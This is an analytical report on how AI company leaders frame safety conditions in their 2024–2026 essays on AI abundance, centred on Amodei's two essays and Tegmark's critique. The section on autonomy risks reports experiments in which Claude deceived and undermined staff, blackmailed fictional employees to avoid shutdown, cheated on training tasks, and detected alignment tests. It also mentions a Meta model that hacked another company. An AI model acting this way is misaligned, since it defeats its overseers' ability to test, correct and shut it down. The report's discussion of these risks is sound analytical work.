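# How AI company leaders state safety conditions in their essays on AI abundance, 2024–2026

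## What the essays are and what counts as a safety condition

In this report, an "abundance essay" is a signed, public piece in which the leader of an AI company describes the large benefits he expects from advanced AI. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a series of these essays, writing about cures for diseases, cheap energy, faster science and people with more power over their own lives. Those benefits depend on the AI being safe, since a system that people cannot trust with a laboratory, or cannot switch off, is unlikely to deliver them. The leaders differ in how openly they tell readers this.

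Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he explains that he usually talks about risks and wrote the essay to sketch the upside. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which the blogger thezvi describes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* as the follow-up on the dangers.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He writes more often than the others, and his essays are much shorter than Amodei's. The first was "The Intelligence Age," in September 2024. In early 2025 he published "Reflections," partly about the board firing him in 2023, and "Three Observations," on the economics of AI. He published "The Gentle Singularity" that June, "Abundant Intelligence" in September, and "Ten years," a piece for OpenAI's anniversary, at the end of the year.

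Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and was its chief executive when he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. Axios called the essay a "personal manifesto" in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A month after publishing it, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

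Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive of Meta, described his idea of "personal superintelligence" in a July 2025 letter, which Madhyamam Online summarised in *Mark Zuckerberg outlines vision for AI 'personal superintelligence'*. He returned to the idea a year later in the Wall Street Journal, with *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). Two weeks later, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, which he signed "Mark".

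| Date | Text | Author | Place of publication | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Altman | personal site | five printed pages |
| October 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace" | Amodei | personal site | 14,500 words |
| January 5, 2025 | "Reflections" | Altman | personal blog | 1,900 words |
| February 2025 | "Three Observations" | Altman | personal blog | 1,300 words |
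| June 10, 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Altman | personal blog | 1,700 words |
| July 2025 | "Personal Superintelligence" | Zuckerberg | Meta's site | 600 words |
| September 23, 2025 | "Abundant Intelligence" | Altman | personal blog | a few hundred words |
| December 11, 2025 | "Ten years" | Altman | OpenAI's site | 900 words |
| January 2026 | "The Adolescence of Technology" | Amodei | personal site | 20,000 words |
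| July 14, 2026 | "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age" | Hassabis | Substack, X and LinkedIn | 1,350 words |
| July 28, 2026 | "The AI Future Is for Everyone" | Zuckerberg | Wall Street Journal | newspaper opinion piece |
| August 10, 2026 | "The Future is for Everyone" | Zuckerberg | Meta's newsroom | 6,500 words |

The artist Ben Grosser printed "The Intelligence Age" three days after it appeared and blacked out most of it. *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser* (Grosser, 2024) preserves the date and is the source for the essay's length of five pages. OpenAI also issued two statements of purpose, in April and June 2026, which belong with Altman's essays because they cover the same promises in the company's name.

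### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human abilities across most mental tasks, but the leaders define it differently. Altman, in *Three Observations*, calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and uses it to mean a system that works at human level on increasingly hard problems in many fields. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Fast Company Middle East, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hassabis's definition requires all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. A machine could meet Altman's definition years before it met Hassabis's, so their forecasts are not directly comparable.

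Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. His definition also includes scale, with millions of copies running at once at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

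Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability in most fields. In January 2025 Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was using the word for something he expected ordinary people to have within a few years.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, though whose goals should count is disputed. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wants a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, whose algorithms are very good at identifying a person's short-term preferences and exploit them in ways that work against that person's long-term ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment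 in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has given it. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or when it meets a situation unlike its training.

Zuckerberg uses "aligned" in a narrower sense than Altman. In Meta's August essay, an agent is aligned when it shares the goals and values of its user, rather than those of the company that built it, within legal and safety boundaries. An agent that helps its user at everyone else's expense is misaligned by Altman's definition but may be aligned by Zuckerberg's, in which case the boundaries or other people's agents have to stop the harm. Whenever Zuckerberg writes that alignment is solved or soon will be, he means this narrower sense.

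Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's network or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The two call for different remedies, because screening customers does nothing about a system pursuing its own aims. But Pachocki expects the distinction to become less clear, because an agent that someone has trained and instructed to do damage is likely to go further than its operator wanted.

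Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In June 2025 Altman described people using AI tools to build better AI as a "larval version" of it. In the full version, AI would repeatedly build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had not reached that point and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Recursive self-improvement matters for safety because the faster each generation of AI produces the next, the less time people have to find a fault before the next system inherits it.

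Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing stronger and stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each one. In OpenAI's anniversary piece, Altman describes it as a way to let people form intuitions about the technology while society and the technology adapt to each other. In *Reflections*, he calls gradual release the best way to make an AI system safe. That claim holds only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from.

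### The forms a safety condition takes

A safety condition is something about the safety of AI that must hold for the promised benefits to arrive. The test is whether the benefits could still arrive if the safety claim were false. Many conditions in these essays are about something other than safety. In "Abundant Intelligence", Altman suggests that a cure for cancer might take ten gigawatts of computing power, which is a condition about supply (the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World reprinted the passage in *Sam Altman*, 2025). Many risks are also not conditions. If chatbots make some people lonelier, that is a harm, but the cancer cure could still arrive.

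Suppose an essay promises that AI will end malaria within ten years. Suppose also that AI will do so only if people keep control of the systems involved. A writer can handle that dependence in five ways, shown below with invented sentences.

- Conditional clause: "If we keep these systems under control, they will end malaria within ten years."
- Stated assumption: "I will assume that we have kept control of these systems, and ask how soon they could end malaria."
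- Step in a plan: "We will make sure that we can control these systems, and then we will set them to work on malaria."
- Unstated assumption: "These systems will end malaria within ten years."
- Denial that the condition is needed in its usual form: "Nobody has to control every one of these systems, because thousands of rivals will keep each other in check while they end malaria."

The conditional clause is the most familiar of these and the easiest to write. It shows that the outcome is uncertain, but a writer can add "if we get this right" to any sentence without giving odds or naming who has to get what right. The wording is also slightly misleading. Taken literally, "if we keep control, AI will end malaria" means that control is sufficient for the cure, while the safety condition is that control is necessary for it, though most readers will take the sentence to mean both.

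A writer who states an assumption is more candid about what they have left out. But everything after the assumption depends on it, sometimes for thousands of words. The later sentences look like plain forecasts, so quoting one alone presents a conditional claim as unconditional.

A writer who presents a safety condition as a step in a plan commits to an order of events. Critics can later check whether the first step was finished before the second began. This check is more useful if the writer has explained what finishing the first step would look like.

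Unstated assumptions are the hardest to handle fairly. Every forecast rests on countless assumptions, such as that no asteroid will hit the Earth, and it would be unreasonable to accuse an author of hiding them all. An omission is worth counting when people in the field seriously doubt that the missing condition will be met. The case for counting it is stronger when the author has treated the condition as an open question in another text.

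Denial differs from silence because the author raises the usual condition and argues that something else will serve the same purpose. That substitute is itself a safety condition. In the malaria example, the rival systems have to check each other, and a reader can ask what happens if they cooperate instead or if one pulls far ahead. An author may use several of these forms in a single essay, even for the same condition.

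### Four questions to ask of every text

For each essay, we look at where the safety condition appears, how much space the author gives to risk, whether he discusses risk elsewhere, and what he assumes has already been handled.

The position of a safety condition in an essay matters because people often stop reading before the end or quote only part of the text. Someone who quotes the promise of abundance will quote the condition too if both are in the same sentence, but not if the condition comes forty paragraphs later. This report also looks for what each author thinks should happen if the condition is not met.

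The space each essay gives to a risk is easy to mismeasure because the essays differ in length by a factor of more than ten, so shares and totals can rank them in opposite orders. If Hassabis gave a tenth of his July 2026 essay to some risk, that would be about 135 words. The same 135 words would be less than one per cent of "Machines of Loving Grace". Word counts also miss changes in a word's meaning. In *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, the marketing trade site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", which helps show what Zuckerberg chose to discuss. It also counted 12 uses of "alignment", but that count doesn't show that he has redefined the word.

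A short treatment of risk may be reasonable if the author has dealt with it elsewhere. A separate safety document is a paper, policy, model report, filing or second essay that discusses risk outside the abundance essay. Some of these documents are frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It matters to the essay's readers whether the author points to the other document and whether that document existed when the essay was published. Amodei's essay on dangers, for example, came out fifteen months after his essay on benefits.

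The tense usually shows when an author considers a safety problem solved. "Now that we know how to control these systems" (another invented example) is a claim about the present that anyone can compare with events, not just an assumption for the sake of argument.

The answers to these questions describe what a company leader has told the public, but they are poor evidence of what the leader believes, because the essays are written partly to persuade. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the economics newsletter Faster, Please!, read "The Gentle Singularity" as a serious piece that Altman meant both to inform and to persuade. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, described many of his statements as closer to "pitches". Amodei warned in 2024 that AI companies praising the benefits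 of AI can come off as propagandists. Meta's essay shared its slogan with an advertising campaign that had started some weeks earlier, as Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported. None of this proves insincerity, since a leader can believe what he is promoting and can also have worries that he leaves out of the essay.

The essays also do not show what the companies do. Roy Austin, once Meta's vice president of civil rights, replied to Zuckerberg within three days, and the title of his reply, *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Austin, 2026), points to the difference between what the essay says and what Meta does. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg does not mention the incident.

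## Amodei's 2024 essay on benefits

A writer describing the benefits of AI can assume that the AI will be safe, as long as he tells readers so. "Machines of Loving Grace" is the fullest example of this approach. In the first paragraph, Amodei calls the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, and in the second he says he will sketch a world with powerful AI "if everything goes right".

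Amodei phrases "if everything goes right" as a condition but uses it as a stated assumption that sets the essay's scope, and he does not estimate how likely it is. The phrase is vague, since "everything" could cover alignment, misuse, war and bad policy. He is much more exact about what the AI can do. He asks readers to assume that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon, says he will look at the five to ten years after that, and lists six properties the system will have. None of the six is that the AI pursues the goals its users intend, though he does compare it to a smart employee who asks for clarification when necessary.

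### Why he usually writes about risk

Amodei knows that some people take him for a "doomer", so he explains why he and Anthropic have written so little about benefits. His first reason is leverage. He argues that market forces will bring about AI and many of its benefits anyway, "unless the risks derail everything", whereas people can do a lot to change how likely the risks are. This makes sense for new drugs, which companies already have strong reasons to pursue. It fits less well with his later sections on poverty and democracy. He says there that good outcomes will take a great deal of deliberate effort, which by his own logic means that work on those benefits would have leverage too.

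His second reason is that he worries about sounding like a propagandist, and he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what you own. Third, he wants to avoid grandiosity. He dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Last, he wants to avoid what he calls "sci-fi" baggage. He says that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes people take the subject less seriously and brings in "unstated assumptions" about what kind of future is desirable.

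This last reason is a problem for safety, because a writer who avoids science fiction's themes may also avoid loss of control, which is a common one. In *AI #86*, thezvi worried that avoiding these themes would exclude good predictions just because novelists had made them first. He also quoted Paul Crowley, who found it strange to imagine a million Nobel-level minds thinking at a hundred times human speed and then suppose that nothing out of science fiction happens.

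Amodei wrote the essay because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people and they also need something to fight for. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defended him on those grounds in a comment that thezvi reprinted. Critch thought the essay would help the people building AI work together towards a positive vision, but agreed that it was not the best reading for someone writing laws about AI. An essay for developers can leave out the arguments about risk more safely than one for legislators, because developers already know them.

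### How decades of biology fit into five to ten years

The essay's central promise is that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. To reach this estimate, Amodei applies an idea from economics to intelligence. More intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He therefore asks how much being smarter would speed up a given task and what would hold it back. He lists five limits and applies some to biology in much more depth than others.

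| Limit | Amodei's general example | How he uses it in the biology section |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed | His main reason for expecting a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between theories | He replies that AI can design and run the experiments that produce better data |
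| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | He expects new measuring tools to cut through much of it |
| Constraints from humans | Rules and misplaced fears held back nuclear power | He allows about a year of delay per drug for clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | He does not use it |

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, or mRNA vaccines, and that together these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more intelligence would produce more of them, partly because the same few researchers keep making them, which points to skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for gene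 editing. The successful projects were also often small and neglected, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical about getting a century of progress in a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and animal experiments take time. He is less worried about clinical trials. He says they are slow mostly because the average new drug barely works, and that regulators move faster when a treatment is clearly effective, as when they approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. He expects that, if all this is right, medicine will eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

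Amodei discusses recursive self-improvement in a footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the same outside limits will still apply. The footnote covers speed but not whether each new generation of AI would stay aligned, which matters even if the newer systems do little to speed up biology. thezvi also doubted the premise, and said he would be very surprised if AI stayed at roughly this level for five years or more while the economy carried on as normal.

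### Where alignment enters

Amodei discusses alignment in this analysis under "constraints from humans". He writes that many things cannot be done without breaking laws, hurting people or disrupting society, and that "an aligned AI would not want to do these things". He adds in parentheses that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He then turns to the regulation of clinical trials, supersonic flight and elevators.

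Amodei's forecast of the pace of change depends on alignment, as does his forecast of the benefits. Rules about clinical trials slow down an AI only if it respects them, so Amodei has to assume alignment to explain why human constraints limit the AI at all.

The benefits Amodei predicts in biology also depend on safety. He describes a "virtual biologist" that runs lab robots, directs people and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data. An AI with that much access could do serious harm if it had goals of its own, or if the person instructing it wanted to make a pathogen. His list of cures covers nearly all "natural" infectious disease, so it leaves out engineered diseases.

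Amodei omits the safety condition when he sums up the biology section. He predicts that AI-enabled medicine "will allow us" to compress the century's progress, and the only condition he repeats is that powerful AI has been developed.

Readers disagreed about whether Amodei's essay makes predictions. thezvi reprinted an exchange in which Matthew Barnett took the word "predictions" literally and complained that Amodei had made some of them tame for society's sake. Another reader replied that the essay describes a desirable future and doesn't predict one. thezvi liked the essay but warned that it was easy to mistake for a baseline scenario. He said Amodei had assumed a can opener, a reference to the joke about an economist on a desert island who plans to open his tinned food by assuming he has one.

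Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Amodei was confused to set alignment aside. He compared it to describing the wonderful light shows we could have if nuclear explosions took any shape we liked. Controlling the explosion is the hard part, so we can infer little from its size about how good the result would be. thezvi, who quoted the analogy, thought it went too far but had a point, because Amodei never says what method of control he is assuming, and it seems to work differently from one section to the next.

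Habryka's objection seriously weakens the essay as a forecast, but less so as a reason to work on alignment, since people deciding how much effort to put into a problem need some idea of how much good solving it would do.

Amodei makes the same assumption in the sections on the mind and on work. In the first, he discusses interpretability, which is research into what happens inside AI systems. Anthropic does this research partly to make AI safer, but here he presents it as a way to learn about brains. In the second, he wonders how people will live once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply. He mentions two possibilities, a large universal basic income and an economy run by AI systems. Those systems would distribute resources to people based on what they think it makes sense to reward, using a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". Everybody's income would then depend on the alignment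 of those systems. Amodei says all these ideas have plenty of possible problems, but doesn't single out this one.

The benefits described in the section on poverty depend on different conditions. Amodei thinks perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he calls annual growth of 20 per cent in the developing world a "dream scenario". Corruption and weak institutions could prevent both, even if every AI system worked perfectly. This is in tension with his opening claim that the risks are the only obstacle.

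Amodei repeats the condition in the closing pages, saying that this world is plausible "if everything goes right with AI". He adds that he doesn't know whether it is realistic, and that everyone, including AI companies, will have to help prevent the risks. He then argues that the values of the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, tend to win because fairness and cooperation draw people onto the same side. thezvi objected that superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture, and that its human citizens' values have nothing to do with its success. If thezvi is right about the novels, the Culture's happiness depends on how the Minds behave, and Amodei does not mention them.

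### The proposal for a lead by democracies

In the section on peace and governance, Amodei stops assuming a good outcome. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he thinks it will favour health. AI could help both sides of any conflict and seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

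Amodei offers a plan rather than a forecast. He calls it an "entente" and says a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, describes roughly the same strategy. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy, until its opponents were isolated and better off accepting the same terms. In the best case, Amodei writes, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

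The danger in this section is that governments will misuse AI. Amodei no longer assumes that people will use AI well, but he still assumes that it will do what its owners tell it. A coalition cannot get military superiority from weapons it cannot control. thezvi found it strangest here that the essay doesn't explain how people came to control AI, because that would probably decide a lot about who ended up in charge of it.

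Others doubted the plan would work even if the AI obeys. Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher whom thezvi quoted, pointed out that rival governments facing permanent inferiority would not have to give up. They could respond with blockades or cyber-attacks before the coalition gained its advantage, or seek an agreement. The writer T. Greer questioned Amodei's hope that liberal values would win elections everywhere once people had free access to information.

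### Tegmark's reply

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), published within weeks of Amodei's essay, attacked the missing assumption most directly. Its author, Max Tegmark, leads an MIT research group that has worked on AI safety since 2017. He argued that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. Both sides would then lose as soon as either one finished, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

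Amodei's fear of permanent dictatorship is a serious reason to want a lead, and readers discussed it at length under Tegmark's essay. One of them wrote the disagreement as a formula:

P(lasting dictatorship) = P(lasting dictatorship, given that people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Two people can agree about dictators and still disagree about whether to race. In an invented example, both men put the first factor at 60 per cent. If people have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, the risk of lasting dictatorship is 54 per cent and a race may look worthwhile. If they have a 20 per cent chance, the risk of dictatorship falls to 12 per cent, but only because machines take over in the other 80 per cent of cases.

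In his replies, Tegmark argued that even someone who thinks dictatorship is far more likely than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He said both countries could instead build strong but controllable systems and keep deterring each other.

He calls those systems "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps us reach specific goals. Companies would have to show that a system met national safety standards before releasing it, much as drug makers do. For AGI he wants numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, which regulators require to have a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour. A company could not deploy AGI until it provided such guarantees. The standards would also cover the development of systems that might prove uncontrollable.

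One reader complained that under this definition "tool AI" was only a new name for safe AI. The complaint is fair, because Tegmark promises cures and cheap goods from tool AI, and his definition of the term includes the safety condition. But he also says who must prove that the condition holds and what happens until they do, whereas Amodei in 2024 leaves both questions open.

Tegmark and Amodei also disagree about how much the world would lose by waiting. Tegmark thinks AGI would add little for now to what tool AI can deliver. Amodei's compressed century depends on an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, and he says the most common mistake he encounters is to see it as just a data tool. If Amodei is right, a twenty-year delay would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. That still wouldn't justify a race that nobody was likely to survive, so the argument depends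 on how likely people are to keep control of AGI.

Tegmark expects governments to restrict AGI out of self-interest, since an uncontrollable system would overthrow its makers too. But his plan works only if the leaders of both countries believe this. A government that thinks it can control AGI will see an ordinary arms race and want to win it.

### What a lead could buy

Amodei gives the best answer to Tegmark in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay that does not name him. The essay gives democracies' lead in AI a purpose it lacked in 2024. Amodei argues that if democracies are clearly ahead as they approach powerful AI, they can "spend" part of that lead on safety research before going further and still stay ahead of their authoritarian rivals. If the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, he argues, neither will dare to slow down. He thinks well-enforced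 export controls on chips could provide a lead of one or two years.

This responds directly to Tegmark, because it uses the lead to gain the control he says is missing. It also shows how much Amodei had assumed six months earlier. He now calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and says they could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He bets that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years of April 2025, or between 2030 and 2035. A two-year pause starting in 2027 would end before then. The timing works if Anthropic meets its more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, or if powerful AI arrives later than he fears.

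Using the lead to address risk would also require companies to slow down. In a footnote, Amodei says he is "quite skeptical" that this is possible, even among companies in democratic countries, given how much money AI is worth. He compares the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thinks a slowdown would be just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability is the most likely way to find it. This creates a circular problem for the plan, because interpretability research needs the extra time but is also the most likely source of the evidence needed to persuade people to allow it.

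Tegmark has not changed his mind. In a later post, he wrote that people who work on AI safety are increasingly split, and that one side wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is inevitable.

Amodei also still supports the coalition. In a May 2026 paper on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic said that democracies "must lead" in developing and deploying AI, and credited their current advantage in computing power partly to export controls. The following month, Amodei set out his proposals for governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

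Yao Xu and Guo Borui summarise Amodei's proposals in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Under these proposals, the United States and its allies would coordinate on AI risks, share the critical parts of the supply chain and tighten controls on chip exports. Amodei also wants outside auditors to carry out compulsory tests of the largest models, as in aviation safety, and would let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks. This brings him closer to Tegmark, who had also drawn a comparison with aircraft, though Tegmark would keep AGI off the market until its makers had proved it safe.

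The revised plan has drawn political criticism too. The Decoder headlined its article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An article in Current Affairs, responding to Amodei's essay on risks, accused him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that the writer considered dangerous. Yao and Guo noted that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, and argued that a policy meant to protect all of humanity would apply the ban everywhere.

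In 2024 Amodei wrote that the entente would need close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. On June 12, 2026, the day after he published his policy essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff. Fudan University researchers report that the company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers, including those in allied democracies.

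## Amodei's 2026 essay on risks

Fifteen months after his essay on AI's benefits, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could prevent those benefits. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. He writes that "Machines of Loving Grace" described the dream of a civilization that had reached adulthood, "where the risks had been addressed".

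The 2026 essay states the safety condition more clearly than the 2024 essay does. A reader could take the earlier phrase, "if everything goes right", as a hope for good luck, but the later phrase, "had been addressed", means that people dealt with the dangers before the cures came.

Amodei identifies these dangers by imagining that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. They think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would want to know whether they are hostile, whether terrorists could hire them and whether a dictator could control them. Even if they were peaceful, they might wreck the job market or change the world too fast for anyone to cope.

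Amodei groups these worries into five classes of risk and discusses them one at a time, assuming that people have already solved the earlier ones. This makes each danger easier to follow, though he admits near the end that humanity will have to face them all at once. He believes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, but he gives no probabilities and says he does not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

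### AI acting on its own aims

Amodei calls this class "autonomy risks", which covers what this report calls loss of control. He rejects two simple views of it. The first is that companies train AI to obey, so it can no more rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner can turn on its owner. He replies that developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in their models.

On the opposite view, powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Developers train a model on many kinds of task, and power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns a general habit of seeking power, which it eventually applies to the real world at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks this argument rests on several hidden assumptions, chiefly that a model pursues a single narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text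 they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

Amodei worries that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be persistent, coherent and destructive. The possible damage grows as models become more capable. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves extinction for eating animals.

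Amodei supports this with experiments on Claude. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, researchers told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch. Models from other major developers often did the same.

Amodei describes an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments in which researchers told Claude not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling it instead to cheat whenever it could, and explaining that this would help them understand the environments. Some critics say such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training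 may contain similar traps that look obvious only in retrospect.

Testing a model before release may not reveal these problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that some of its alignment tests were tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model so that it no longer recognised that it was being tested, it behaved worse.

Amodei proposes several defences. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that describes the values and character the company wants it to have. Interpretability can help check whether Claude has that character. Amodei also wants companies to monitor their models in use and publish the problems they find, and he wants the law to require every leading developer to be this open. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require some of this openness.

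Amodei is optimistic about the combination of safeguards, but worries most about the laws and the least responsible companies. He thinks it is feasible to train Claude during 2026 so that it "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution. That may not be enough at the scale he describes. If each of his 50 million AI geniuses made one important decision a day, and one in a million of those decisions went wrong, there would be 50 failures every day.

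### Misuse by terrorists and governments

In the second class of risks, AI follows instructions, and someone instructs it to help kill many people. Amodei argues that few people now have both the ability and the motive. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, whereas the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the skill. AI could give the loner that skill. Amodei is less concerned about AI supplying isolated facts than about it helping someone over weeks or months. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

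Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people would want to carry out such an attack or have the patience for it. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one across millions of people and several years.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with biological weapons and runs a separate classifier that blocks dangerous answers. For some models, the classifier makes up nearly 5 per cent of running costs. Competitors could save that money by dropping their own classifiers, so Amodei thinks voluntary action will not be enough. He also supports making screening compulsory for companies that make DNA to order, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He expects less from vaccines and air purification, because a pathogen spreads faster than people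 can organise a response.

Amodei is probably even more worried about governments. Dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Fully autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit, and an AI that had interacted with someone for years could target them with very effective propaganda. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. In 2024, he had presented a coalition of democracies as the solution.

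Amodei still wants to arm democracies with AI for defence, except in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic opponents. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He is most confident about refusing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a measure he calls "simple but extremely effective". He also wants an international taboo against the worst abuses, but admits that political opinion has turned against this kind of cooperation.

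### Jobs, wealth and indirect effects

Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Workers who lost their jobs to machines in the past could move to other work, but AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once and would also be good at the new jobs. In 2024, Amodei was more hopeful. He argued that people could stay employed by doing the work where AI's advantage over them was smallest, perhaps even for a while after powerful AI arrived. He now says this reasoning starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because trading with them may not be worth the trouble.

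Amodei also fears that the owners of AI will become rich enough to control governments. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing.

Amodei's remedies include better data on job losses, more philanthropy and progressive taxes. He says Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But he regards all these measures as ways to buy time, and hopes that AI will help redesign the economy.

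The last class of risk covers problems that success could cause. People might live much longer or alter their own intelligence before society had adapted. They might become addicted to AI, or let it tell them what to do at every moment. Amodei suggests improving Claude's constitution and using AI to anticipate such problems. This works only if developers have already dealt with the first class of risk. He calls this a hope and says it is "not guaranteed".

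### Which promises now have conditions

| Risk in the 2026 essay | 2024 promise that depends on avoiding it | Condition Amodei now gives |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own aims | All of them, most directly a century of biology by AI that runs laboratories | Developers can train, inspect and monitor AI well enough to trust it |
| Misuse for destruction | An end to nearly all natural infectious disease | All leading companies block help with weapons |
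| Misuse to seize power | Peace and the spread of democracy | Democracies stay ahead and limit their own use of AI |
| Economic disruption | Fast growth and a living for everyone | Governments share out the gains |
| Indirect effects | Longer lives, an "AI coach" for everyone, a sense of purpose | AI serves people's long-term interests and society adapts |

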